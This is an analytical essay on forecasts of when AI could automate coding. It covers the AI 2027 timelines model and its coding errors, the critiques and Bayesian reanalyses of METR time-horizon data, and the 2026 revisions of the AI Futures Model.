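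The subexponential runs, in which each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, push the forecast dates later. They reach ten work-years after 168 months and 1,200 work-years after 365 months. They make up only a tenth of the runs, but they contribute to the long tail of late dates.

### From the inputs to the published dates

The simulation then shortens all these waits, because AI systems that help with research should speed up the development of later ones. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that half of AI progress came from better algorithms and half from more computing power. AI help speeds up only the algorithmic half, by a factor of about 1.1 at the start and 8.5 (Lifland's median) by the time a superhuman coder exists.

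The speed-up at any moment depends on what fraction of the distance AI has covered. With median speed-ups, every wait therefore shrinks by the same proportion, to about 52% of its original length. After adding 4 months for speed and cost and subtracting the 1.2-month lead of internal models, the central run with a constant doubling time ends in mid-2028. The central superexponential run ends around December 2026. Lifland's published median of August 2027 lies between them. (This rough calculation ignores a slowdown after 2029 that the simulation also includes.)

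Lifland and Jurkovic also published results from a second model, and FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed a combined forecast from three professional forecasters. The table gives medians with 80% ranges.

| Forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon model, April 2025 | August 2027 (October 2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | – |
| Time-horizon model, May 2025 | February 2029 (April 2026 to 2052) | – | – |
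| Second model, April 2025 | December 2028 (December 2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Second model, May 2025 | March 2030 (February 2026 to 2095) | – | – |
| All things considered, April 2025 | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The second model, benchmarks-and-gaps, starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on METR's RE-Bench tasks. It then adds time for AI to close further gaps, such as handling large codebases and working without ready-made tests. Lifland gave this model more weight because the time-horizon model must represent all such difficulties with one number, the required horizon.

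The simulation draws the gaps with a correlation of 0.7, because if one turns out to be hard, the others probably will too. This makes the range much wider. At that correlation, the sum of six equally uncertain gaps has about 2.1 times the standard deviation it would have if the gaps were independent.

#### The May 2025 update

A month after publication, Lifland revised both models, largely in response to suggestions from a reader, Peter Johnson. The changes to the time-horizon model moved its median 18 months later. Lifland listed the effect of each one:

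| Change | Effect on the median |
|---|---|
| Better modelling of diminishing returns to research | 13 months later |
| Superexponential growth becomes more likely as horizons lengthen | 5 months later |
| Error added to the share of progress that comes from software | 3 months later |
| Error added to the 10% reduction per doubling | 1 month later |
| Starting share of software progress raised from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier |
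| New schedule for growth in research staff | None |
| New schedule for growth in computing power | None |

Each effect is an estimate from 5,000 runs. Lifland warns that these estimates aren't precise to within a month or two, so they don't add up exactly to 18 months.

The date range changed far more than the median. The late end of the range moved from 2039 to 2052, and its width grew from about 14 years to about 26. The list covers only medians, so it doesn't show which changes widened the range.

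An input that barely moves the median can still widen the range considerably. Allowing for error in the 10% rate moved the median by one month, but changing the rate from 5% to 15% shifts the date in the central superexponential run by 23 months. Faster and slower rates largely cancel in the median while pushing the ends of the range apart. The schedules for staff and computing power could also matter more than the list suggests. Slower growth in either during the 2030s can't delay a run that ends in 2029, but it could delay the late runs by years.

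#### All things considered

The all-things-considered ranges are the forecasters' own views, adjusted for influences outside the models, such as geopolitics and the economy. Lifland's median of 2030 is more than two years later than his April result from the time-horizon model, because he expected the factors missing from the model to slow progress more than speed it up. Jurkovic's range widened from eight years to 14. Four days after publication, the late end of Lifland's range changed from 2050 to after 2050.

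These ranges better reflect what the forecasters believed, but readers can't check how the forecasters made the adjustment. All the forecasts, even those with the widest ranges, also assume that there is no large catastrophe, serious supply disruption or deliberate slowdown by governments or AI companies. The forecasters couldn't rule these events out.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the simulation code. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), titotal called the published date ranges "severe underestimates of the uncertainty" and objected to both the model's structure and its inputs. The AI 2027 team replied briefly at the time and at length in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (December 2025). The team accepted several corrections and paid titotal $500, but it maintained that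 the model was useful and defended the superexponential curve.

#### The missing errors

titotal pointed out that the starting horizon had no error although METR's graph shows clear error bars, and found it "crazy" that the 10% rate had none either. The team answered that including an error in the starting horizon was plausible but wouldn't have much effect. The variance calculation supports the team on this point. The missing error in the rate was the more serious omission, and Lifland had already added one in the May update.

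titotal also derived the result that the horizon becomes infinite after D/0.1, and noted that the curve could start at a nanosecond and still reach a trillion years before the end of 2029. A Reddit user had run a similar test on the simulation itself by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

Starting from a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds adds about 36 doublings. At a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, these would take more than 13 years, not counting any speed-ups. On the superexponential curve they add less than 8 months, because the extra doublings come at the end, when each takes almost no time. The superexponential runs therefore kept the forecast's peak in 2026, while the other runs moved its median by years.

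The team replied that this test misuses the model. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, the doubling time should depend on the horizon, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. With this rule, starting at 15 nanoseconds would add about 160 years.

That answer is sensible, but it makes the starting horizon matter more. If the true horizon in early 2025 was 7.5 minutes, the doubling to 15 minutes would take 5 months and delay every later date on the curve by the same amount. Changing the starting horizon without adjusting the doubling time moves the date by less than one month. A simulation that adds an error to the starting horizon without linking it to the doubling time will therefore understate the error's effect. Even so, 5 months is small compared with the 53 months between the forecast dates at the fast and slow ends of the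 doubling-time range on this curve.

#### The coding error

titotal's most consequential finding came from running the speed-up formula backwards. It implied that algorithmic progress in 2022 ran at about 0.6 times its speed without AI help. AI tools can hardly have slowed research by that much, and Jurkovic's own estimate was that they had sped it up by 3 to 30%.

The cause was a coding error. Lifland had meant the extra speed from AI to grow exponentially, from 0.1 at the start to 7.5 with a superhuman coder. Halfway there, algorithmic progress would run at 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87 times its normal speed. The code instead applied the exponential to the whole multiplier, which gave √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06 times at the same point. The simulation therefore greatly overestimated how much AI would speed up research in the years before the milestone.

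In December 2025 the team disclosed that correcting the error moves the median 9 months later. The correction must also widen the range, because the speed-ups shorten every wait by the same proportion. With Lifland's median speed-ups, the corrected formula reduces a wait to about 65% of its original length instead of 52%. With a constant doubling time, the doubling-time range alone then gives waits of 26 to 95 months instead of 21 to 77, which is a range about a quarter wider.

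Together with the May changes, the correction moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The new median is well inside the original 80% range, so the revision doesn't show that the range was too narrow. But most of the 27-month shift came from fixing the model, not from new data about AI, and a simulation that varies only its inputs can't account for errors in the model itself.

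Lifland also disclosed a mistake in estimating how long it would take to get from a coder with human speed and cost to one that was fast and cheap enough. He had used a median of 6.9 months, which became the 4-month input after an adjustment for how cheap AI systems already were. Corrected reasoning would have given about 9 months from one set of data and 22 months from another.

#### The choice of curve

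titotal's broader objection was that METR's data can't identify the growth curve. titotal fitted two curves to the data, each with three adjustable numbers, and the fits were almost equally good. One was the superexponential curve, which becomes infinite by 2030. The other speeds up more gently and gives a horizon of a few months at that date. titotal also drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story about which data points to ignore. Their dates for a superhuman coder ran from less than a year away to ten years away to never.

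The team agreed that many curves fit the data, and relied on two arguments that don't depend on the fit. The first, which Kwa and colleagues also accept, is that horizons must eventually become infinite if AI can do every task humans can. The second is that long tasks depend on a few general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can do a 1,000-year task probably needs little more to do a 2,000-year one. titotal doubted the second argument, partly because AI systems learn from examples, and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

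Neither argument determines when growth speeds up or by how much. Lifland later estimated the relative difficulty of various jumps in horizon, without checking what his answers implied for the formula. His comparison of hours with weeks implied that each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last, while his comparison of weeks with years implied about 30% less. He therefore considers the formula too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones. The team's successor model keeps the formula, with a median reduction of 8% per doubling.

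The choice of growth curve strongly affects the probability of an early date. In *The practical value of flawed models*, another reader of the code set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero because it looked suspicious. Lifland said in a comment under titotal's post that making the same change to the updated model still leaves a more than 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. With superexponential growth included, the two updated models gave about 25 to 40%.

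titotal made a similar complaint about the second model. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, which predicted that AI would match the best humans on those tasks in 2026. But the simulation used each forecaster's own range for that date instead, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The team defended such adjustments and agreed that its description should have been clearer. For a reader judging the width of the range, the difference matters, because the width came from the forecaster and not from the fit.

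A graph that the team circulated with the scenario caused further confusion. Neither model had produced its curve of rising horizons, on which each doubling was supposed to get 15% easier, not 10%. The team later found that, because of a separate coding error, the curve didn't follow the 15% rule. People had tested the forecast by comparing new METR results with this graph. According to *Response to titotal's critique*, the graph showed higher horizons for 2025 than the model's central path, so a result that matched the graph was ahead of the model.

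### What later measurements can test

Later data can test the doubling time better than any other input, and so far it has been fairly accurate. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, the best 80% horizon would have grown from 15 minutes in March 2025 to about two hours by spring 2026. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview was 3.1 hours. By December 2025, the team had lengthened its median doubling time to between 5.5 and 6 months. In January 2026, METR published an estimate of 4.3 months for the period since 2023.

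The required horizon is much harder to check. In the AXRP interview, Lifland says the two main limitations of forecasting from time horizons are that the shape of the superexponential curve is very hard to set and that people disagree wildly about the ability required to fully automate coding. More measurements of current models may help with the curve, but finding the required horizon would take evidence of how much of an AI company's coding its models can take over at a given horizon.

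## A Bayesian reanalysis with four growth curves

Lifland wasn't sure that METR's data favoured superexponential growth over exponential growth. Soon after METR published version 1.1 of its task suite, Jonas Moss fitted four growth curves to the new results in a post on the forum LessWrong, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026). All four fitted the past data about equally well, but they gave very different dates for reaching the longest horizons.

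### From two steps to one model

METR fits its trend line as if every model's horizon were known exactly. The top of Claude Opus 4.5's 95% interval is almost four times the bottom, yet its horizon counts as much in the fit as one measured much more precisely. METR's bootstrap captures much of the resulting error in the slope, but each round still weights all horizons equally.

The earlier step, estimating the horizons, also loses information, because METR fits each model separately and treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. Suppose twenty models have all failed a task listed at 10 minutes. The task is evidently harder than most of that length, but if the next model fails it too, METR's fit counts that as failing an ordinary 10-minute task.

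Moss instead estimated the difficulty of the tasks, the ability of the models and the trend over time all at once. The method comes from item response theory, which statisticians developed for exams. A student's raw score depends on which questions were in the exam, so the theory uses everybody's answers to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. Here the AI models are the students and METR's tasks are the questions:

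p(success) = σ(discrimination × (ability − difficulty))

difficulty = a + b × log(human time) + the task's own deviation

ability = trend(release date) + the model's own deviation

As before, σ is the logistic function. Each task has its own discrimination, which is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The second line converts difficulty into human time, so an ability can be expressed as a time horizon. The tasks' deviations from the average difficulty for their length were large. A task one standard deviation harder than that average is as hard for AI as an average task 4.7 times longer.

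A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, an assumption about how plausible different values are, and updates it with the data. This produces many possible versions of the whole model, each of which gives a date when the trend reaches a required horizon. A 95% credible interval contains the middle 95% of those dates. If the model and the prior are right, the true date has a 95% chance of being inside it.

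### Four curves with about the same fit

The four curves differ only in how ability changes with release date. Ability corresponds to the logarithm of human time, so linear growth in ability means exponential growth in horizons.

| Curve for ability | Adjustable numbers | Growth in horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | Exponential |
| Quadratic | 3 | Superexponential |
| Power law | 3 | Slower or faster than exponential, depending on the data |
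| Saturating | 4 | Levels off at a ceiling |

Moss compared the curves with a leave-one-out score, which measures how much probability a model gives to results left out of the fit. The scores differed by at most about 6 points. The average squared error of the predicted success rates was 0.067 for all four curves.

This test is probably not very sensitive to the shape of growth. Leave-one-out scores normally omit one result at a time rather than a whole AI model. GPT-5's results on all the other tasks, for example, already give a good estimate of its ability, so the trend hardly matters for predicting the omitted result. Even in Epoch AI's stricter test, which predicted later models from earlier ones, several curves performed almost equally well.

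Moss also fitted a curve on which horizons become infinite at a finite date, as they do on AI 2027's 10%-per-doubling curve. The estimate of that date barely moved from the prior, so the data contained almost no information about it. The power-law curve allowed for slower-than-exponential growth, but the fitted growth was faster than exponential.

The priors therefore matter a good deal. Moss let AI coding assistants choose them and did not test others, expecting the choice to have little effect because there is so much data. That expectation seems reasonable for the recent doubling time, but less so for the rate at which the doubling time is shrinking, which the data hardly constrain.

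### The crossing dates

With exponential growth, the doubling time is 4.3 months (95% credible interval 3.7 to 5.1). METR's since-2023 estimate is also 4.3 months, with a slightly wider interval. The table gives the mean date at which each curve reaches two 50% horizons, with 95% credible intervals. Moss chose 125 years because the AI Futures Model, the successor to the AI 2027 forecast, uses it as a required horizon.

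| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential (linear ability) | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

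The width of the exponential curve's interval for the 125-year horizon comes almost entirely from uncertainty in the doubling time. The AI models' average release date is September 2024, and the fitted line reaches the 125-year horizon about 22 doublings later. Those doublings end in June 2031 if each takes 3.7 months, and in late 2033 if each takes 5.1 months.

For the date of reaching a one-month horizon, the exponential curve's interval is 14 months wide, while the intervals of the three curves that reach it span 26 months together. For a 125-year horizon, the widths are 28 and 63 months. If a forecaster gives each of the three curves a one-third chance, the choice of curve accounts for about half the variance in the one-month date and about three fifths in the 125-year date. The rest comes from uncertainty within each curve. The quadratic and power-law intervals are wider than the exponential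 one because they also include uncertainty about how much the growth is speeding up.

Adding the saturating curve would widen the range much further. If all four curves are equally likely, the median date for a 125-year horizon moves from around the end of 2030 to around the end of 2031. The 80% range would have no latest date, because in about a quarter of cases the horizon never reaches 125 years.

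### The case for a ceiling

The saturating curve almost never reaches one month because its ceiling is too low. The curve is S-shaped, and the fit places its ceiling not far above the ability of the best models so far. There are no results from stronger models that could raise this estimate, so it depends heavily on the prior and on small irregularities in the latest results.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) of the University of Pennsylvania made a stronger claim for a ceiling. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 frontier models and found that the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, had already passed on 6 June 2025, whereas METR had put it far in the future.

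Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to the horizons rather than their logarithms, so missing a recent model's horizon by 20 minutes adds far more to the error than missing GPT-2's entirely. The last few models therefore determine the curve. The curve's squared error was much smaller than that of METR's exponential, but METR had fitted its exponential to logarithms, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two figures aren't directly comparable.

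Later models have already passed the ceiling that this curve implies. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. On version 1.0 of the suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had 138 minutes in August, which suggests a ceiling of three to five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at 12 hours, and the interval for Claude Mythos Preview starts at 8.5 hours. The newer suite raises horizons somewhat, but not enough to explain the difference. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks this forecast first among predictions that called a levelling-off too early, ahead of years of solar power forecasts.

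Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to refute. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning, with inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. They prove that a product of staggered S-curves can look exponential until the last one flattens. Continued growth then depends on new technologies arriving, which we can't infer from past horizons. Ge and colleagues write that data alone can't rule out either a plateau or continued exponential growth.

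### Data back to 2019

Thomas Kwa of METR replied to Moss's post that data going back to GPT-2 would narrow the choice of curves. He expected the linear curve and a power law slightly faster than linear to fit the whole period best, and the others to fit the early models badly. If he was right, the quadratic curve's dates, which are the earliest in the table, would have much less support.

Moss then merged the results from versions 1.0 and 1.1 and refitted all four curves. Their scores were even closer, within about 3 points of each other. However, including the older AI models put a visible bend in the trend that none of the smooth curves followed well, and the four may have scored alike because they all missed it. Moss preferred the newer data alone, since the bend comes roughly where those data begin.

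Tomas Korenblit, a data science student who commented later, fitted two straight lines that meet at a bend in early 2024, close to the date others have found in METR's trend. A method that weights models by their predictions gave the bent line 64% of the weight against a single straight line, which Korenblit described as "a lean, not a clear win". Ability grew nearly eight times as fast after the bend as before. That ratio may depend heavily on two versions of GPT-4, released eight months apart in 2023, whose horizons on version 1.1 are almost identical.

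A bend in the growth trend in 2024 weakens the case for the quadratic curve. If growth sped up once and has been steady since, a forecaster should extend the recent straight line. A quadratic curve fitted to the same models would project that growth keeps accelerating.

### One month in calendar hours

Moss doesn't define "one month", but the dates imply a calendar month of about 730 hours, not METR's 167 working hours. September 2028 is 33 months, or 7.7 doublings at 4.3 months each, after GPT-5.2, the latest model in the data. Counting back 7.7 doublings from 730 hours puts the trend at about 3.6 hours in December 2025, while starting from 167 hours puts it at only 50 minutes, far below METR's 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2.

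A calendar month is 2.1 doublings longer than a working month. Using a working month for METR's one-month horizon therefore moves the exponential date about nine months earlier, from September 2028 to December 2027. The quadratic date moves about six months earlier, to spring 2027, because doublings take less time on that curve.

The 125 years also seem to be calendar years. The exponential curve takes 46 months, or 10.7 doublings, to get from one month to 125 years, which is about the number of doublings needed if the month and the years are measured in the same kind of hours. If a year were 2,000 working hours, as in the AI 2027 forecast, the exponential curve would reach 125 years in October 2031 instead of July 2032, and the quadratic curve would reach it about five months earlier than in the table.

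Even after this conversion, the exponential curve reaches METR's one-month horizon half a year later than June 2027, the date given by METR's since-2023 doubling time and Opus 4.6's measured horizon of 12 hours. The doubling times are the same. The dates differ because Moss's line was at a little under 5 hours when Opus 4.6 came out.

GPT-5.2 was already 0.7 of a doubling above the line, while Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were about 1.4 doublings above it. This increase of about 0.7 slightly favours the faster curves. But it is smaller than the error in either later model's horizon, and METR's correction for noisy task times would remove nearly all of it for Opus 4.6.

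### Human times treated as known

Moss warns that all the credible intervals are too narrow because the model treats the human time for each task as exact. Moss had one average time per task, typically from two or three people. A fuller model would estimate the true time along with the other unknowns. This would widen every interval, and Moss thinks the effect could be large.

Independent errors in the task lengths have a limited effect on the estimated trend in ability, because the model already lets each task be harder or easier than its length suggests. But they distort the conversion from difficulty to length, because they make difficulty appear to rise less steeply with length than it really does. A given gain in ability then converts into too many doublings of task length, which makes the estimated doubling time too short.

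METR's measurements of the noise allow a rough estimate of this effect. If the task lengths spread evenly over 13 doublings, random errors account for about 6% of their variance and make the doubling time about 6% too short. Correcting this would move the exponential date for 125 years roughly half a year later. This calculation leaves out any shared tendency to overestimate long tasks.

Korenblit added the missing layer for errors in human times to the model, using the separate timings that METR had published. People's times for the same task had more extreme values than the usual lognormal distribution predicts. Assuming much larger errors in the researchers' estimates, in line with METR's experience, barely changed the results. This suggests that random errors aren't the main source of uncertainty missing from Moss's intervals.

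Repeated attempts at the same task may be another reason the intervals are too narrow. In the October 2026 reanalysis by Drew Nguyen and Fithian, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, whereas independent attempts under METR's fitted curve would give about 60%. Differences in task difficulty explain some of that agreement, but Nguyen and Fithian still needed to add an allowance for correlated attempts. A standard item-response model lacks this allowance, so it counts eight attempts as more evidence than they provide.

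The conversion also has to hold far beyond the data. METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, and 125 calendar years is another 15 doublings. Moss's model assumes that difficulty keeps rising linearly with the logarithm of task length. Nguyen and Fithian, who found one flat stretch among short tasks, see no prior reason to expect much longer tasks to follow the same line. A flat stretch among those longer tasks would bring the date forward, and a steep one would delay it. The intervals in the table don't account for either possibility.

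### How the 80% dispute moves the dates

A forecast that requires 80% success depends on what the 80% refers to. Moss distinguished a typical horizon, the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty, from a marginal horizon, the length at which it completes 80% of all tasks. The marginal horizon is shorter because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. If a model succeeds on 80% of average tasks, 96% of easy ones and 40% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each, its overall success rate is 72%. At 50% success, the effects of hard and easy tasks cancel, so the two horizons are equal.

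| Curve | One month, typical 80% | One month, marginal 80% | 125 years, typical 80% | 125 years, marginal 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | February 2029 | October 2030 | December 2032 | August 2034 |
| Quadratic | February 2028 | January 2029 | February 2030 | December 2030 |
| Power law | April 2028 | June 2029 | September 2030 | September 2031 |

On the exponential curve, choosing the marginal definition delays both horizons by the same 20 months, as expected from an error in level. Moss's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet show the same gap, with a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes, a difference of 4.7 doublings. According to the post's summary, the choice moves timelines by at most about a year, but that is true only for the two faster curves.

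Moss preferred the marginal definition because it describes success on a random task, and concluded that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. METR's researchers agreed about the definition but not about the size of the error. Kwa replied that METR's curve is already closer to the marginal definition, because the fit uses every attempt at every task of a given length, including the hard ones. Moss accepted that calling METR's figures typical had been a mistake, but still doubted that they matched the marginal definition.

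Kwa compared METR's estimate of 42 minutes for the latest model in the first version of the post, apparently Opus 4.5, with Moss's estimates of 110 minutes (typical) and 5 minutes (marginal). At a doubling time of 4.3 months, starting from 5 minutes instead of 42 delays any forecast date by 13 months.

Alexander Barry, the statistician who wrote METR's March note on modelling assumptions, had built his own Bayesian model, which also used the marginal definition. Its 80% horizons for recent models were about twice as long as METR's, which would make forecast dates about four months earlier. Its 50% horizons were often somewhat longer too, but most of the differences were within the error bars.

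Barry thought the disagreement came mainly from the tasks that nobody had timed. If a researcher estimates that a 30-minute task takes 10 minutes, the task looks unusually hard for its length. Moss's model counts this as a real difference in difficulty, which widens the spread between tasks and shortens the marginal horizon. Barry handled the estimated tasks separately and used only timed tasks to calculate the 80% horizons. Moss agreed that this could explain the gap.

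Given Barry's explanation, the 20-month delay looks too long. METR's March note suggests that correcting for noise should raise 80% horizons by perhaps 20%, though the increase could be anywhere from zero to 50%. A 20% increase moves the forecast dates only about one month earlier.

### Bayesian and related models since then

Barry's March note lists a fully Bayesian model as future work for METR. He expected more complex models of this sort to give estimates of individual horizons within METR's existing confidence intervals. That expectation doesn't extend to forecast dates, because METR's intervals don't account for the choice of growth curve.

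Nguyen and Fithian's item-response model includes AI systems released after Moss's post, but it isn't Bayesian and doesn't use release dates, so it can't show which of the four curves is best. When they plotted the estimated abilities directly and rescaled them, the points almost coincided with METR's horizons. METR's trend may be a better record of growing ability than of growing task length. In that case, the recent trend in ability is fairly secure, and much of the uncertainty in a 125-year date comes from converting ability into time.

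*BRIDGE* (2026) uses the same link between difficulty and human time in reverse. It estimates a task's difficulty from AI results, then predicts how long people would take, without timing anyone. This could provide lengths for long tasks that are too expensive to time. But the prediction assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of time, so these lengths can't show whether that relationship holds beyond 30 hours.

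## The AI Futures Model and its 2026 revisions

Several growth curves fit METR's data about equally well, so a forecaster has to choose one partly by judgement. The AI Futures Model, which replaced the AI 2027 timelines model in December 2025, represents that choice as an adjustable number, and the forecast date depends heavily on it. Lifland's 80% range for the arrival of an automated coder ran from mid-2027 to 2085. In April 2026 he moved his median one and a half to two years earlier because of new measurements and guesses, a small change compared with the width of that range.

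### From time horizon to date

An automated coder exists once a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is a somewhat lower bar than AI 2027's superhuman coder, which also had to be much faster than the best engineer.

The older model extended METR's trend over time. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead extends it over effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. The model first converts METR's trend from months into effective compute, using an estimate of how fast effective compute is growing now. It then extends the trend to the required horizon, which gives the effective compute that an automated coder needs. Finally, it simulates the growth of the leading company's effective compute to find when it reaches that level. If growth in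 computing power slows in the 2030s, horizons also grow more slowly, even if each doubling takes the same amount of effective compute as before.

The simulation draws many inputs at random in each run, including the present doubling time, the required horizon and the change in difficulty from one doubling to the next, but the success rate is always 80%. The projections of staff and computing power each seem to be a single series. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts in August 2026, called these projections "somewhat rough" and noted that nobody had updated them since December.

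With Lifland's median inputs, the AI 2027 model forecast a superhuman coder for January 2027, while the new model forecasts one for December 2031. AI Futures Project attributes about two of those five years to smaller speed-ups from AI before the milestone. Slower growth in staff and computing power adds about one year, and so does counting the computing power that experiments need. New parameter values add the last year, including 0.6 years from 80% horizons growing more slowly than the old inputs predicted. Nearly all of the shift therefore came from changes to the model and its assumptions. The new model gives a 9% chance that a superhuman coder arrives before the old model's median date.

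### How much easier each doubling gets

The model has an input called the doubling difficulty growth factor (f). Each doubling of the horizon takes f times as much growth in effective compute as the one before. Horizons grow exponentially with effective compute if f is 1, superexponentially if it is below 1, and subexponentially if it is above 1. The median is 0.92, so each doubling takes 8% less growth in effective compute than the last.

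Kwa wrote in METR's January 2026 note that this input can move the date of the first automated coder "between 2028 and 2050", and that there is little data for setting it. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he gives the later date as 2049 and counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model, compared with 8 in his own model.

The late date seems to come from a value that isn't extreme, f = 1 (constant difficulty), combined with Lifland's other inputs, which the model's website used by default until January. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads AI Futures Project, reported 2034 for constant difficulty with his own inputs, and 2035 in a later forum comment. A forum user who tried the setting on the website got 2042. Values of f above 1 can delay the date without limit.

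A simple calculation shows why the same assumption gives such different dates. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 49 minutes in November 2025 and assumes a working year of 2,000 hours. It leaves out speed-ups from AI and any change in the growth of staff or computing power. The column headings give each forecaster's median doubling time and required horizon.

| Difficulty factor f | Kokotajlo, December (5.5 months, 3 years) | Kokotajlo, April (4 months, 1 year) | Lifland, December (5.5 months, 125 years) | Lifland, April (4.5 months, 125 years) |
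|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | July 2028 | October 2027 | October 2028 | April 2028 |
| 0.92 | August 2029 | June 2028 | May 2030 | July 2029 |
| 1 | October 2031 | August 2029 | March 2034 | September 2032 |

At f = 0.92, Kokotajlo's two dates are close to his published medians of late 2029 and mid-2028. At f = 1, the full model gives much later dates than the table. For Kokotajlo's December inputs it gives 2034 instead of October 2031, and for Lifland's apparently 2049 instead of March 2034. This is probably because constant difficulty pushes the milestone into the 2030s, when the model assumes slower growth in computing power and staff, and that slower growth delays the milestone further. If so, much of Kwa's 22-year span comes from this slowdown.

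The span of dates also depends on keeping the required horizon fixed at 125 years. In the comments on AI Futures Project's post, a physicist argued for exponential growth and suggested that an 80% horizon of one month might already be enough for a superhuman coder. Kokotajlo called exponential growth with a lower requirement a reasonable view. With f = 1, a 5.5-month doubling time and a one-month requirement (167 working hours), the simple calculation gives spring 2029, slightly earlier than Kokotajlo's December inputs give at f = 0.92. Forecasters who expect exponential growth will often choose a lower requirement too, so changing only f exaggerates how much reasonable forecasts differ.

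Kokotajlo's argument for a value below 1 uses a simple picture. Suppose the quality of a piece of work rises in a straight line with the time spent on it. AI starts higher, because it can produce a good first attempt at once, but humans improve faster. The time horizon is the point where the two lines cross:

horizon = AI's head start / (human rate of improvement − AI's rate)

As AI's rate approaches the human rate, the denominator goes to zero and the horizon goes to infinity. The physicist objected that more time eventually stops helping any finite mind. Kokotajlo replied that curved lines lead to the same qualitative conclusion. Even if he is right, the argument doesn't determine whether f should be 0.85 or 0.98. In the table, even a change from 0.85 to 0.92 moves his December date by 13 months.

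### The ranges before and after April

All dates in the table are for an automated coder, except where it says AGI.

| Forecast | Median | Range or probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland's model output, December 2025 | Late 2030 | 90th percentile in 2062 |
| Lifland's own view, December 2025 | Mid-2032 | 80% range from mid-2027 to 2085 |
| Kokotajlo's own view, December 2025 | Late 2029 | About 9% by the end of 2026; 6% for no AGI even in 2050 |
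| Lifland's own view, April 2026 | Mid-2030 | Shown in a chart |
| Kokotajlo's own view, April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Shown in a chart |
| Halstead's model output, August 2026 | Before 2030 | 70% by January 2030, nearly 90% by January 2035 |
| Halstead's own view, August 2026 | Before 2030 | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) states the new medians in the text but shows the distributions only in charts. It also gives Lifland's previous median as early 2032, a few months before the December figure. A reader commenting on the update asked for a plot of how the whole probability distributions had changed, or at least a list of values.

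A rough substitute is to assume that the times to Lifland's 10th and 90th percentiles shrank in the same proportion as the time to his median. In December, his 10th percentile was 1.5 years away, his median 6.5 years and his 90th percentile 59 years. Under this assumption, his April range would run from early 2027 to the mid-2060s. The late end would be about 20 years earlier than in December, a shift ten times as large as the median's.

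The shift in Lifland's median is more fairly compared with the five years between the 10th percentile and the median of his December forecast than with the full range. That range is nearly 58 years wide, mostly because of its late tail, which makes the shift look negligible. If the early half of the December distribution is lognormal, the new median is at roughly the 37th percentile of the full distribution. A calibrated forecaster should expect revisions of that size quite often, so the shift is no evidence that the December range was wrong.

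Lifland's own past forecasts support the same conclusion. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), his median for AGI moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July and 2035 in November, before the April 2026 update brought it forward by about 1.5 years. A range of only two or three years would not have contained all of these medians.

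The January post also corrects newspapers that compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the date the new model gives when every input is set to its median. In a distribution with a long late tail, the most likely year comes before the median, and running the model with median inputs can give yet another date. Part of the delay the newspapers reported therefore came from comparing two different measures.

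In reply to a reader's question, an author said that another year of data should reduce the uncertainty in the forecast dates on average, but could easily increase it if progress looks slow. Later dates are harder to pin down because, in the model, computing power and staff grow more slowly by then.

### Measurement and judgement in the April shift

AI Futures Project attributes the shorter timelines to several changes. The forecasters switched to version 1.1 of METR's task suite and added Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced his required horizon from three years to one.

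The simple calculation gives a rough estimate of each change's effect. At f = 0.92, cutting the doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months brings Kokotajlo's date forward by 12 months, and the lower requirement brings it forward by another two to three. Together they account for most of the published shift of about a year and a half. With constant difficulty, the shorter doubling time would bring the date forward by 19 months and the lower requirement by six.

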